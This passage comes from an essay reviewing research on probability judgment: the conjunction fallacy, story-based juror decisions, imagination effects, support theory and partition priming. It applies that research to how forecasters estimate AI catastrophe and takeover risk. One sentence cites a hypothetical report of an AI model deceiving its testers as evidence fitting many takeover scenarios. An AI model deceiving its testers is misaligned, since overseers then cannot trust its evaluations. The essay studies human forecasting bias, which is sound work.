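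average estimate = (1 − 2d)P + d.

If d is 5%, an event with a true probability of 90% gets an average estimate of 86%, and an event with a true probability of 1% gets 5.9%. Random errors raise estimates of rare events because most episodes don't contain the event, so there are many more chances to count an episode by mistake than to miss one.

With the same error rate for single events and pairs, the average estimate for a pair could never exceed the average for one of its parts. People would then commit the conjunction fallacy at most half the time, far less often than they do with Linda. Costello and Watts therefore added a little extra error for pairs, which they write as Δd, on the grounds that people must make two decisions about each episode instead of one:

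average estimate for a pair = (1 − 2(d + Δd)) × P(A and B) + d + Δd.

Suppose a catastrophe has a true probability of 1%, and the catastrophe together with some detail has a true probability of 0.1%. Let d be 5% and Δd be 1.5 percentage points, values that Costello and Watts found to fit one set of data. The average estimate for the catastrophe is 0.9 × 1% + 5%, or 5.9%. For the catastrophe with the detail it is 0.87 × 0.1% + 6.5%, or about 6.6%. The more detailed event is ten times rarer but gets the higher estimate. Costello and Watts give a general condition for such a reversal:

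Δd × (1 − 2P(A and B)) > (1 − 2d) × (P(A) − P(A and B)).

In this example the left side is about 0.015 and the right side is 0.0081, so the condition holds. The detail need not have anything to do with the catastrophe.

Some of the evidence for this account comes from experiments without stories. In each of two experiments by Jiaying Zhao and colleagues, which Costello and Watts reanalysed, 45 people looked at sets of 20 coloured shapes. They estimated the chance that a random item would have one feature, such as being red, or two, such as being a red square. When the true chance of a single feature was 30%, estimates averaged 31% and 29% in the two experiments. When the true chance of a combination was 10%, they averaged 19% and 17%. The formula fitted best with d at 5% and Δd at 4 points, which gives 17% for that combination. It fitted less well when the true chance of the combination was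 40%, giving 42% when people answered about 50%.

Costello and Watts also cite experiments by Igor Gavanski and David Roskos-Ewoldsen, who asked about the hair colour and number of eyes of aliens on imaginary planets. Participants knew only the probabilities, but they made the error as often as in problems like Linda's with matching probabilities. Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen then combined statements about different people, such as "Linda is a feminist" and "Bill plays jazz". Errors were as common as when both statements were about one person. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which people respond only to the fit between the parts, since Linda's politics and Bill's hobby don't form a story.

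The result seems to conflict with the heart attack problem, where splitting the facts between two unrelated men halved the error rate. Costello and Watts explain the difference through probability. Suppose 10% of men have had a heart attack, 30% are over 55, and 7.5% fit both descriptions. The chance that one man has had a heart attack and an unrelated man is over 55 is then only 3%. With d at 5% and Δd at 4 points, the average estimates are 14% for the heart attack alone, 15.2% for the heart attack and age in one man, and 11.5% for the two facts in different men. More than half of people should then make the error when both facts concern one man, and fewer than half when they don't, as Tversky and Kahneman found. In this account, a causal link raises the estimate only because causally linked events happen together more often.

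The noise model also has weaknesses. Costello and Watts compared it with error rates for 29 combinations from an experiment by John Fisk and Nick Pidgeon, and the simulated rates were off by only 3.9 percentage points on average. But the simulation chose the best-fitting joint probability for each combination, within the limits set by probability theory. Costello and Watts say this shows that the model can match the results, not that it predicts them in detail. The simulation also rated combinations above both of their parts too rarely, in 1.5% of judgments compared with 9.1% of the real ones.

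The Istanbul forecasters' estimates are harder to explain by random error. With d at 5%, no average estimate can fall below 5%, but they put the chance of a break in diplomatic relations at 0.14%, so their error rate would have to be far smaller. For extremely rare events, the model's estimate for a pair can be at most (d + Δd) / d times its estimate for one part, which is 1.8 times with the values from the coloured shapes and 1.3 times with the values from Fisk and Pidgeon's data. The forecasters' ratio was 1.6 for the question about oil and 3.4 for the one about Poland. Random error might therefore explain the oil result, but it would explain the Polish one only if pairs had several times the error rate of single events. The comparison is rough, because the forecasters' figures are geometric means and the fitted values come from much larger probabilities.

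A related idea is that people average the probabilities of the parts when they should multiply them. A formula from Nilsson, Juslin and colleagues gives the less likely part more weight. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance and a weight of 0.8, and an election result has a 50% chance, the estimate for both together would be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10.8%. Adding a likely step to an unlikely disaster would therefore raise the estimate even if the step were irrelevant. Costello and Watts object that averaging implies errors at least half the time for every pair, whereas some pairs produce them 10% of the time or less. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a study of number sense and probability judgment, credits both averaging and evidential support, and there is no reason to expect only one process.

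### What a detail can teach the reader

People who give a higher probability after reading a detailed scenario may have learned something from it. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, object that the conjunction rule assumes nobody learns anything from the description. The rule concerns probabilities that one person holds at one time, on the same information, so it does not limit how far an estimate may rise after the person learns more.

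This may have happened in Istanbul, if the mention of Poland reminded forecasters of a cause they had overlooked. The mistake would be to leave the estimate for an outcome unchanged after learning of a new way it could happen. Researchers could check for this by asking people again how likely the outcome alone is, after they have read the scenario.

New information could explain the estimates for the Californian flood in the same way. It can also explain some errors by people who rate statements one at a time, if they rate the plain outcome, then read about a cause and don't revise their first answer. It doesn't explain why most students preferred the feminist bank teller when they saw both statements together. It also doesn't explain the students' bets on rolls of a die, where they had nothing to learn, or the errors that remained when Miao and colleagues paired a political forecast with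 a meaningless digit.

Learning about the routes to an outcome doesn't always raise people's estimates either. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) examines cases in which people judge an outcome less likely after seeing the probability of each route to it. In a reanalysis of the original experiments, a small group of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect.

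The explanations make different predictions about AI forecasts. Suppose one forecaster estimates the chance that AI causes a country's power supply to collapse, and other forecasters judge the same outcome with something added.

| If this raises estimates | Adding a well-known cause | Adding a cause few have thought of | Adding an unrelated coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Rise | Rise | No rise |
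| Support from the evidence | Rise if the background supports the cause | Rise if the background supports the cause | No rise |
| Random error | Rise if the outcome is rare enough | Rise if the outcome is rare enough | Rise if the outcome is rare enough |
| New information | Little or no rise | Rise | No rise |

Of these, only new information would favour undramatic scenarios. Most people who forecast AI risk have already heard stories about a machine that turns on its makers, so they should learn little from another. They could learn more from a description of how a country might gradually lose the ability to run its own institutions.

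The errors may also have more than one cause. Marshall and Meins found that adults made fewer errors when they thought aloud, but not on a task with objective probabilities. That would make sense if the descriptions caused some errors and a more general weakness with numbers caused the rest.

### How jurors decide by story

Research on jurors is closer to the experience of reading a long AI scenario than theories of the conjunction fallacy are, because it deals with whole stories rather than one or two added details. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, argue that jurors turn the evidence into a causal story, learn which verdicts are available, and choose the verdict that best matches the story, so that the story determines the decision rather than the evidence itself.

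Their earlier studies left the direction of cause uncertain. Jurors who reached different verdicts had different stories in mind, and they were more likely to "remember" sentences that fitted their own story even when nobody had said them. But jurors might pick a verdict first and invent a story to justify it. To find out, Pennington and Hastie played a recorded summary of a real murder trial to 130 college students, with 50 statements for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence. Each side's statements came either in the order in which the events had happened, which makes a story easy to build, or in the order in which witnesses had given them at the trial. These were the shares who voted to convict:

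| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The conviction rate moved by 47 points between the two extremes, although every student heard the same statements. New information can't easily explain the difference. Coherence in Shogenji's sense can't either, because a set of statements has the same score whatever order they come in. The order did change how easily the students could see the connections.

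The advantage of story order largely disappeared when both sides used it. The conviction rate was 59% when both did and 63% when neither did. If forecasts work the same way, story order would raise the judged probability of a takeover scenario most when readers compare it with an undramatic catastrophe that isn't told as a story. But the students were choosing a verdict on a past event rather than estimating the probability of a future one.

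Later research suggests what kinds of story jurors build. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes a study in which 20 students thought aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a chronological story. Although the defendants were all corporations, the students usually explained events by inferring a motive, most often greed. Twelve students considered whether the company had caused the harm, and seven of them asked whether the harm would have happened without the company's action. If humans slowly lost influence to AI, the harm would often have happened without any single firm's action, because its competitors would have automated anyway. People who look for causes this way might find no culprit and underrate the danger, or they might invent a culprit to complete the story. There is no direct evidence for either possibility.

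Hastie also reports that mock jurors who heard a weak defence story convicted more often than those who heard only the prosecution's story. A weak account of how society would stop a dangerous AI might similarly raise readers' estimates of the probability of disaster, even if its author meant to lower them.

Griffin argues in *Narrative, Truth, and Trial* that the story model of verdicts is incomplete, and that trials reach their version of the truth through a mixture of narrative and other kinds of inquiry. AI forecasters also use methods other than narrative, such as extrapolating trends and asking how often similar events have happened.

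The conviction narrative theory of Samuel Johnson, Avri Bilovich and David Tuckett makes a more sweeping claim about choices under radical uncertainty, where people can't list the possible outcomes or assign them probabilities. It holds that people adopt a story that feels right as an explanation of what they know, use it to imagine the future, and choose according to how that future makes them feel. Long-range AI risk looks like a case of radical uncertainty, but AI forecasters do state probabilities, and a theory in which stories replace probabilities doesn't explain how a forecaster gets from a convincing story to 5% rather than 20%.

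*Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) describes a process that could affect such numbers. In their model, a judgment is a network of beliefs, feelings and pieces of evidence, with positive links between those that go together and negative links between those that conflict. The mind adjusts the strength of each element until the favoured conclusion and everything that supports it are strong and the rejected conclusion is weak. The evidence leads people to a conclusion, and they reinterpret the evidence to fit that conclusion as it forms. Simon and Read think this usually serves people well, because it lets them reach a decision from conflicting information. It leads to bias when some element has more weight than it deserves.

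For a forecaster, such an element might be a vivid first impression that an AI takeover is coming. Each step towards it could then seem more likely. If the forecaster's probability for each of seven steps rose from 80% to 90%, the probability of the whole chain would rise from 21% to 48%. The chain would still be less likely than any of its steps, so the forecast would obey the conjunction rule. An experiment that tested only for violations of that rule would miss the bias.

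## Does an outcome seem more likely once it has been vividly imagined?

People who imagine an outcome often come to think it more likely, but the effect depends on how easily they can picture it. Some recent experiments found no similar effect. Vivid descriptions have a weaker effect, which researchers have mostly measured on attitudes rather than probability judgments. None of these experiments tested AI forecasters.

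Someone who thinks about an AI takeover may imagine the outcome (for example, a city after machines have cut its power), explain what would lead to it, or read another person's vivid description of it. A long scenario usually involves all three, so separating their effects requires an experiment.

### Imagining and explaining

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had won (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. The students already knew that either man might win, so they can't have learned much from the exercise. New information is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference, though it may explain some of the effects of added details.

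In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. The effect may therefore not carry over to every way of asking for a forecast.

Earlier researchers had found that people who explain a hypothetical event come to think it more likely, and assumed this was because the explanation creates causal links. Carroll therefore asked some students in both experiments to explain the event as well as imagine it. Their predictions did not differ from those of students who only imagined it, but each experiment had fewer than 100 students and could easily have missed a small additional effect of explaining. OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic*, a teaching text,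 traces Carroll's reasoning to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who proposed that imagining an object and seeing it involve similar mental processes.

Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter extended the work in 1982 to events in people's own lives. They asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested, and in both cases people came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. They also visited homeowners and either described the benefits of cable television or asked them to imagine enjoying them. About 47% of those who imagined having cable later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the others. This is a large effect, but the study measured whether homeowners subscribed, not how likely they thought it was, and imagining cable may simply have made them want it more.

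Koehler (1991) reviewed such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and concluded that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. He argued that both tasks lead people to assume temporarily that the possibility is true and check how well it accounts for what they know. This changes how they see the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what information they look for, which puts the alternatives at a disadvantage. If so, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it, even if the task involves no mental pictures.

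On Koehler's account, an analyst who spends a month working out how an AI system could seize power should become more confident in a takeover, because the work involves assuming that one happens. Spending the month on a less dramatic scenario, such as a slow loss of human influence, should likewise raise confidence in that scenario. A bias towards good stories would therefore arise only if people spend more time on the scenarios that make good stories.

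### When an outcome is hard to picture

Carroll explained his results by availability, which Tversky and Kahneman introduced in 1973. People who use availability judge how common or likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Sometimes they recall examples, such as divorced acquaintances when estimating the local divorce rate. For an event that has never happened, they have to construct examples. Someone judging a politician's chance of losing an election, for instance, might think of ways the politician could lose support. People forecasting an AI catastrophe also have to construct examples, although films and novels provide some ready-made ones.

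If people judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can imagine it, an event that is hard to imagine should seem unlikely. Steven Sherman and his colleagues tested this in 1985 in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (reprinted as Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012). They told students that Hyposcenia-B, an invented disease, was spreading on campus. Some students read symptoms that were easy to imagine (low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches), while others read symptoms that were hard to imagine (a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver). Within each group, some students rated how likely they were to catch the disease after only reading the symptoms, and others first imagined having it for three weeks.

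Students who imagined the headaches and muscle aches thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who only read about it. Students who tried to imagine the inflamed liver thought they were less likely to catch it than those who only read about it. The comparison with readers makes this result convincing because both groups had the same reason to think the disease was rare. An inflamed liver is less common than a headache, so people might expect a disease that causes one to be less common too.

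This is the best experimental reason to expect people to underrate undramatic catastrophes. Anyone who has seen a few films can picture robots in the streets. Someone who tries to picture people losing influence over their own institutions may imagine a bank clerk confirming a machine's decision, which doesn't look like a catastrophe. Like a malfunctioning nervous system, this loss of influence is hard to picture. If forecasters treat that difficulty as a sign that the loss won't happen, they will underestimate its probability.

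But the students lowered their ratings after trying to picture the symptoms, so forecasters who work from economic trends and never try to picture the result might not lower their estimates in this way. A dull scenario can also be easy to picture, such as an ordinary office with fewer people in it each year. A sudden attack with a weapon based on unknown physics would be dramatic but hard to picture. The students rated a personal risk on a ten-point scale, so the result doesn't show how far a forecaster's estimate of 5% would move. Outcomes that nobody tries to picture, such as causes missing from a fault tree (a diagram of the ways a system can fail), raise a separate problem.

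Later research supports availability, with some qualifications. In many of the studies, people list either a few or many examples of something and then make a judgment. People who recall twelve occasions on which they were assertive tend to rate themselves as less assertive than people who recall six, apparently because the last few are hard to find. In a meta-analysis of this large literature, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) found a medium-sized average effect, but also signs that including unpublished results would reduce it by up to a third. The feeling of ease accounted for only about a third to a half of the effect. These experiments mostly concern memories and opinions, not forecasts of unprecedented events.

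### What a vivid description does

Vividness is a property of the description, but ease of imagining also depends on the reader. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, whose definition is widely used, called information vivid if it holds attention and excites the imagination because it is emotionally interesting, concrete and close to the person in time, space or the senses. Researchers usually compare a message containing photographs, personal stories or concrete words with a similar one containing statistics or abstract words.

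Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect of vividness, as researchers had studied it up to then, was "weak if existent at all". Most people nonetheless expect a vivid message to have more influence, and Taylor and others suggested a reason in 1988. In two experiments, people judged vivid messages to be more persuasive, but those messages did not change their attitudes more. People who find a detailed AI scenario powerful to read may therefore overestimate how far it changes opinions.

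A vivid message can be less persuasive than an abstract one. In an experiment by Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly, people who heard a recorded editorial in concrete language agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version. Frey and Eagly thought the vivid language had distracted listeners from the argument.

Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, combined 43 experiments with a total of 7,575 participants and reached a more favourable conclusion about vividness than Taylor and Thompson. They measured the effect in standard deviations, which express the difference between groups relative to the variation within each group.

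| Effect of vividness, in standard deviations | All experiments | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| On attitudes | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| On intentions to act | 0.39 | 0.22 |

An effect of 0.17 is small. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the vivid message would be more favourable than about 57% of those who saw the dull one, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

Even these figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola left out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages, which probably removed some failures. The smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, a pattern that can arise when journals reject small studies with weak results. A statistical test for this bias fell just short of the usual threshold. Blondé and Girandola concluded that bias was unlikely, but a result that close to the threshold is only weak evidence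 for their conclusion.

They also found that vividness changed attitudes about 0.41 standard deviations more when the topic was positive, such as a product for sale, than when it was negative, such as a disease. This is relevant to catastrophe scenarios because human extinction is a negative topic. Vividness also had more effect in experiments where people remembered more of the message, although only eight experiments on attitudes provided that comparison. None of these averages concern probabilities, and people can come to favour a vaccine without changing their estimate of how likely they are to fall ill.

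### Newer experiments on imagined disasters

Recent researchers have tested directly whether imagining a disaster makes it seem more likely, and registered their predictions beforehand so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. In *A Terrible Future*, Bø and Wolff (2019) randomly divided 277 people in Norway into four groups. One group imagined sitting in a restaurant on a future holiday abroad and hearing explosions and gunfire nearby. Another imagined that the same thing had happened on a past holiday. A third thought of three examples of terrorist attacks that might happen abroad, without imagining themselves there, and the fourth did no exercise. All four groups then rated the risk of six kinds of attack. Both scales in the table run from 1 to 7.

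| Exercise | Vividness of thoughts | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined a future attack | 5.56 | 2.67 |
| Imagined an attack on a past holiday | 5.65 | 2.58 |
| Thought about attacks in general terms | 4.49 | 3.05 |
| No exercise | not measured | 2.64 |

Imagining the attack made people's thoughts more vivid but did not make attacks seem riskier. People who thought in general terms gave the highest risk ratings, though the differences could be due to chance. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or larger, so it could have missed an effect as small as those in the vividness literature.

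Bø and Wolff suggested that people already have clear images of terrorism from the news, so imagining another attack adds little. If so, imagining should matter more for dangers that people find hard to picture. Imagining an AI catastrophe, like learning new information about it, would then raise probability estimates more for undramatic scenarios than for familiar ones such as a robot uprising.

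Bø and Wolff tried to test this explanation in a second experiment, reported in *I Can See Clearly Now* (2020), with 170 participants and two effects of climate change, floods and extreme temperatures. After surveying tourists in Bergen, they expected one of the two to be harder to imagine. Participants either imagined personal episodes, such as driving into a flooded road, or thought about the changes in general. Again, imagining personal episodes made no difference to perceived risk. But participants rated the two effects equally easy to imagine, at an average of 4.93 out of 7 each, so the experiment could not test whether imagining matters more for hazards that are hard to picture.

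Bø and Wolff's question also mainly measured how bad floods would be rather than how likely they were. They asked how risky it would be "if you experience more floods", which takes the floods as given, whereas Carroll's students predicted whether something would happen. The newer experiments therefore cast doubt on the broad claim that imagining a disaster makes people see it as riskier, but they neither confirm nor overturn Carroll's result. Bø and Wolff cite other research in which people who repeatedly imagined an event in their own future came to think it more likely.

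In their survey, tourists who found it easier to imagine the consequences of a climate event also thought the event more likely, with a correlation of 0.44, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This fits the availability account, but expecting an event may instead make it easier to imagine, since people may think more often about events they already expect.

*Thinking of future as an older individual increases perceived risks* reports an experiment with a similarly mixed result. People who thought about themselves at an older age reported a higher risk of age-related diseases but not of COVID-19. The researchers suspected that people already overestimated the risk of COVID-19, which left their estimates little room to rise. This explanation, like the one about terrorism, would mean that imagination has most effect on dangers that are not already prominent, but in both cases the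 researchers proposed it only after seeing the results.

### Worry and probability

Imagination has a clearer effect on emotion. The review *Mental Imagery* describes an experiment in which people were told either to picture unpleasant scenarios or to think about them in words. Those who pictured them became more anxious. People also rate mental images as more "real" than verbal thoughts with similar content, and many patients say their images feel real even though they know they are not.

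*After the virtual flood* (Mol, Botzen and Blasch, 2022) found that people who went through a simulated flood in virtual reality then invested more in flood protection. They might have done so because they thought a flood was more likely or because they better understood how bad one would be, and we can't tell which from the investment alone.

Worry and judged probability are partly related. Research summarised in *Worry, Risk Perception, and Controllability Predict Intentions Toward COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors* found that people with more vivid negative images of a risk tended to rate that risk higher, and that feelings of stress accounted for the link. But risk ratings combine how likely an event is with how bad it would be, and Bø and Wolff cite evidence that people rely mostly on how bad it would be. A vivid image could therefore raise the rating without making the event seem more probable.

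A forecaster could read AI 2027, a detailed story about the development of superhuman AI, lose sleep over it, change jobs to work on AI safety, and still give an AI takeover the same 5% probability as before. Someone else could raise their estimate to 10% without feeling anything. A survey that asks only how worried people are about AI would record the first reader's worry but not the second reader's higher estimate.

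## Do outcomes that nobody has described get too little probability?

People usually give a catch-all such as "all other causes" less probability than they would give the causes it covers if someone listed them. They do this even when judging why a car won't start, which involves no story. Forecasters may therefore underrate catastrophes that nobody has described. There is weaker evidence that they underrate catastrophes that somebody has described but that make a dull story.

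### Branches missing from a diagram

Engineers draw a fault tree when a system is too new for them to count its past failures. They put the failure at the top and the ways it could happen underneath. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) shows one for a salt mine used to store radioactive waste, with branches for a meteorite, a volcano and accidental drilling. People choose the branches, so the tree leaves out any cause they don't think of.

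They had tested whether people notice such gaps in an experiment published two years earlier. They asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start, and to estimate how many delays each cause accounted for. One group saw a list of six named causes, such as the battery and the ignition system, plus the catch-all "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the six, plus the same catch-all. The instructions warned everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities. The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

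If people allowed for the causes missing from a short list, its catch-all category would gain all the probability that the full-list group gave to those causes.

| Who judged, and the causes left on the short list | "All other problems" on the full list | On the short list | Needed to match the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
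| Mechanics: battery, fuel, engine | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The two groups of students put only 16% and 28% of the missing probability into the catch-all and gave the rest to the causes still listed. For example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% when the list omitted the starting system, ignition and mischief.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability. That figure is uncertain, though, because only 29 mechanics took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but didn't adjust fully. AI experts may likewise do better than students without fully correcting for what is missing.

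The last column of the table comes from other people's answers, because nobody compared the estimates with records of real breakdowns. The short-list groups may have neglected the causes missing from their list, or the full-list groups may have overrated causes such as mischief because the list named them. At least one set of estimates is wrong, but the results don't show which.

In a second study, people who saw a short list also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. This effect on the total matters more for AI risk than the effect on how people divide it among causes. A forecaster whose list of AI catastrophes omits the slow ones may underestimate the total risk, as well as assign too much of it to the dramatic ones.

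Counting past failures avoids the problem because the count includes failures from causes nobody had imagined. About one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills, according to Slovic and colleagues, and an engineer can start from that figure without knowing what might go wrong. People who forecast AI risk have no such count for existential catastrophes.

### Why naming the parts raises the total

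Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, the psychologist who had reviewed the experiments on imagining and explaining, proposed a general account in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has some support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The probability that A is true rather than B is A's share of the total support:

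P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The theory assumes that a broad description has no more support than its parts have when they are named. Naming the parts may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, or make familiar ones more prominent.

Suppose someone judges whether a country will have a week-long blackout in the next ten years. "A long blackout" has a support of 2 and "no long blackout" has 18, so the judged probability is 2 / (2 + 18), or 10%. The question then changes to "a long blackout caused by an attack, a storm, old equipment or anything else". If these four parts have supports of 1, 1, 0.5 and 1.5, their total is 4. The judged probability rises to 4 / (4 + 18), or about 18%, even though the event is the same and the new question contains no plot.

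The gap can be larger when different people judge the parts. If each person compares one cause with an alternative that still has a support of 18, the four answers are 5.3%, 5.3%, 2.7% and 7.7%. They add up to 21%, about twice the 10% given to the whole blackout. This pattern, in which the whole gets a lower probability than the sum of its parts, is called subadditivity.

Listing the parts of the alternative has the opposite effect. If someone spells out why the lights will stay on, and support for that outcome rises from 18 to 27, the probability of a blackout falls to 2 / (2 + 27), or about 7%. Tversky and Koehler report that experiments confirmed both effects. A list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe should therefore raise estimates of the risk, and an equally detailed list of safeguards should lower them.

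A broad description can fail to bring to mind the examples it covers. Given 60 seconds, Tversky and Kahneman's students listed an average of 6.4 seven-letter words ending in "ing", but only 2.9 with "n" in sixth place, even though the second group includes all of the first. Someone asked about "any AI catastrophe" may similarly think of fewer scenarios than someone asked about particular kinds.

Tversky and Koehler also found more subadditivity when evidence was compatible with several possibilities. This could matter for AI, since a report that a model deceived its testers fits many takeover scenarios. People might raise their estimate for each one, and the total could rise by too much. Subadditivity was weaker when people judged frequencies, so asking for a number of cases out of 100 may reduce it a little.

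### Physicians, and lists that lower the estimate

Physicians also gave subadditive estimates, assigning less probability to diagnoses that were not listed by name. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Donald Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave 59 physicians at Stanford a written description of a woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% between two diagnoses and "none of the above". The others were given three more diagnoses as well. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list. On the long list, it and the three added diagnoses got a total of 69%.

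The researchers also asked 52 physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had suffered a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die within a year of going home, live between one and ten years, or live longer than that. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the four average estimates should have added up to about 100%, but they added up to 164%.

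In at least the second study, the physicians must have given some of the described outcomes too much probability. Subadditivity therefore doesn't always mean that people neglect outcomes that nobody has described. When experts estimate the probabilities of five AI catastrophes separately and the total exceeds their estimate for AI catastrophe as a whole, the separate estimates may be too high, or the overall one too low. The same ambiguity applies when forecasters describe the scenarios themselves, as in exercises that the political psychologist Philip Tetlock ran.

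Support theory also has exceptions. It implies that the probabilities of two rival descriptions always add up to 100%, since each gets its share of the same total. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% for such pairs. They extended the theory to allow for this.

Naming specific examples of an outcome can even lower its judged probability. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004), Steven Sloman and colleagues found that people thought a randomly chosen death in the United States was less likely to be due to "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to "disease", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. The examples probably drew attention to less typical causes of death and away from cancer and heart disease.

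The same could happen with undramatic scenarios. If people think of a robot uprising as a typical AI catastrophe, a question about "a gradual loss of human influence or any other AI catastrophe" might get a lower answer than a question about "an AI catastrophe". A survey writer who adds the slow scenario to make sure people count it could lower their estimates. We can't tell from the studies of diseases whether AI experts would react this way.

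### The pull towards an even split

The number of options on a list can affect probability estimates, whatever the options are. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, argued that people lean towards giving every possibility they consider an equal share of the probability. Two questions about the same event can suggest different numbers of possibilities. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two, so an equal share is 50%, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, which makes it 14%.

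This partition dependence could explain part of the fault-tree result. An equal share is 14% on a list of seven causes and 25% on a list of four. People who shift their answers towards 25% will give too little to a catch-all that should get 47%, and too much to one that should get 5%. A shift towards equal shares therefore gives undescribed outcomes too little probability only when they should get more than an equal share. Support theory, by contrast, implies that people tend to neglect the contents of a catch-all however large its proper share.

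The choice of categories also affects the judged probabilities. Suppose a forecaster's evidence gives undramatic scenarios half the total risk, but the forecaster's answer is a weighted average, with 70% weight on the evidence and 30% on an even split across the listed scenarios. On a list with four dramatic scenarios and one undramatic one, the undramatic one would get 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41% of the risk. If the list had one dramatic scenario and four undramatic ones, the undramatic ones would get 59% between them. The same effect could distort the "other scenarios" answer in a survey of AI safety researchers, making its probability too low if the evidence supports more than an even share, or too high if it supports less.

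In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four small experiments, each of which originally had between 42 and 144 participants. They recruited 603 Americans online after reviewers had approved the plan. Each participant saw all the questions worded either as a choice between two possibilities or as a comparison across a longer list. The table gives the median answers (half the participants answered higher and half lower).

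| Event | Worded as two possibilities | Worded as a longer list | Even split over the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 24% | 15% | 14% |
| Michigan leads the scoring in a seven-team lacrosse league | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| IBM's share price rises most of 30 companies | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| The warmest day of the week is a weekday | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| An applicant gets one of ten jobs for 100 people | 70% | 50% | 10% |

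The list wording raised the estimate in the question about weekdays, so mentioning a whole list doesn't just make people give lower numbers. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so an even split over days gives a higher answer than an even split between yes and no. For IBM, the difference may be due to chance. The lacrosse result passed one of the two statistical tests that Ding and Feldman used and narrowly failed the other.

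The job question most resembles a forecast, because participants had some information to use. They read part of a recommendation letter that described the applicant as cheerful, bright and hard-working but somewhat set in her ways. Their typical answer still differed by 20 percentage points between the wordings. But both answers were far above 10%, so participants relied much more on the letter than on an even split.

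The wording had no clear effect on choices in Ding and Feldman's study. Participants could take $10 for certain or $50 if IBM's shares rose most, and between 21% and 24% chose the gamble under either wording. In the original study, 23% chose it with the two-way wording and 11% with the list. The results may differ because the original researchers paid some participants according to their choices and Ding and Feldman did not.

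Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed". Both descriptions fit the results. Wording changed most of the stated probabilities, though by less than in the original study, and it did not change the choices. Answers to AI surveys that ask for numbers are therefore likely to show some partition dependence. The effect may matter less when a funder decides which risks to work on.

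*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports partition dependence even when people give a lower and an upper estimate instead of a single probability, although a range lets them admit that they don't know.

Forecasters who start with a reasonable estimate might also drop it after reading a scenario whose details reveal nothing about its probability. People did something similar in an experiment reported in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) told them that a man came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, or the reverse. With no other information, people sensibly gave a 70% or 30% chance that he was an engineer. After reading that he was 30, married, able and popular with colleagues, they said 50% whichever group he came from. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to the description resembling engineers and lawyers equally well, but people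 would also say 50% if they simply split the probability evenly between the two options.

### Many unlikely routes

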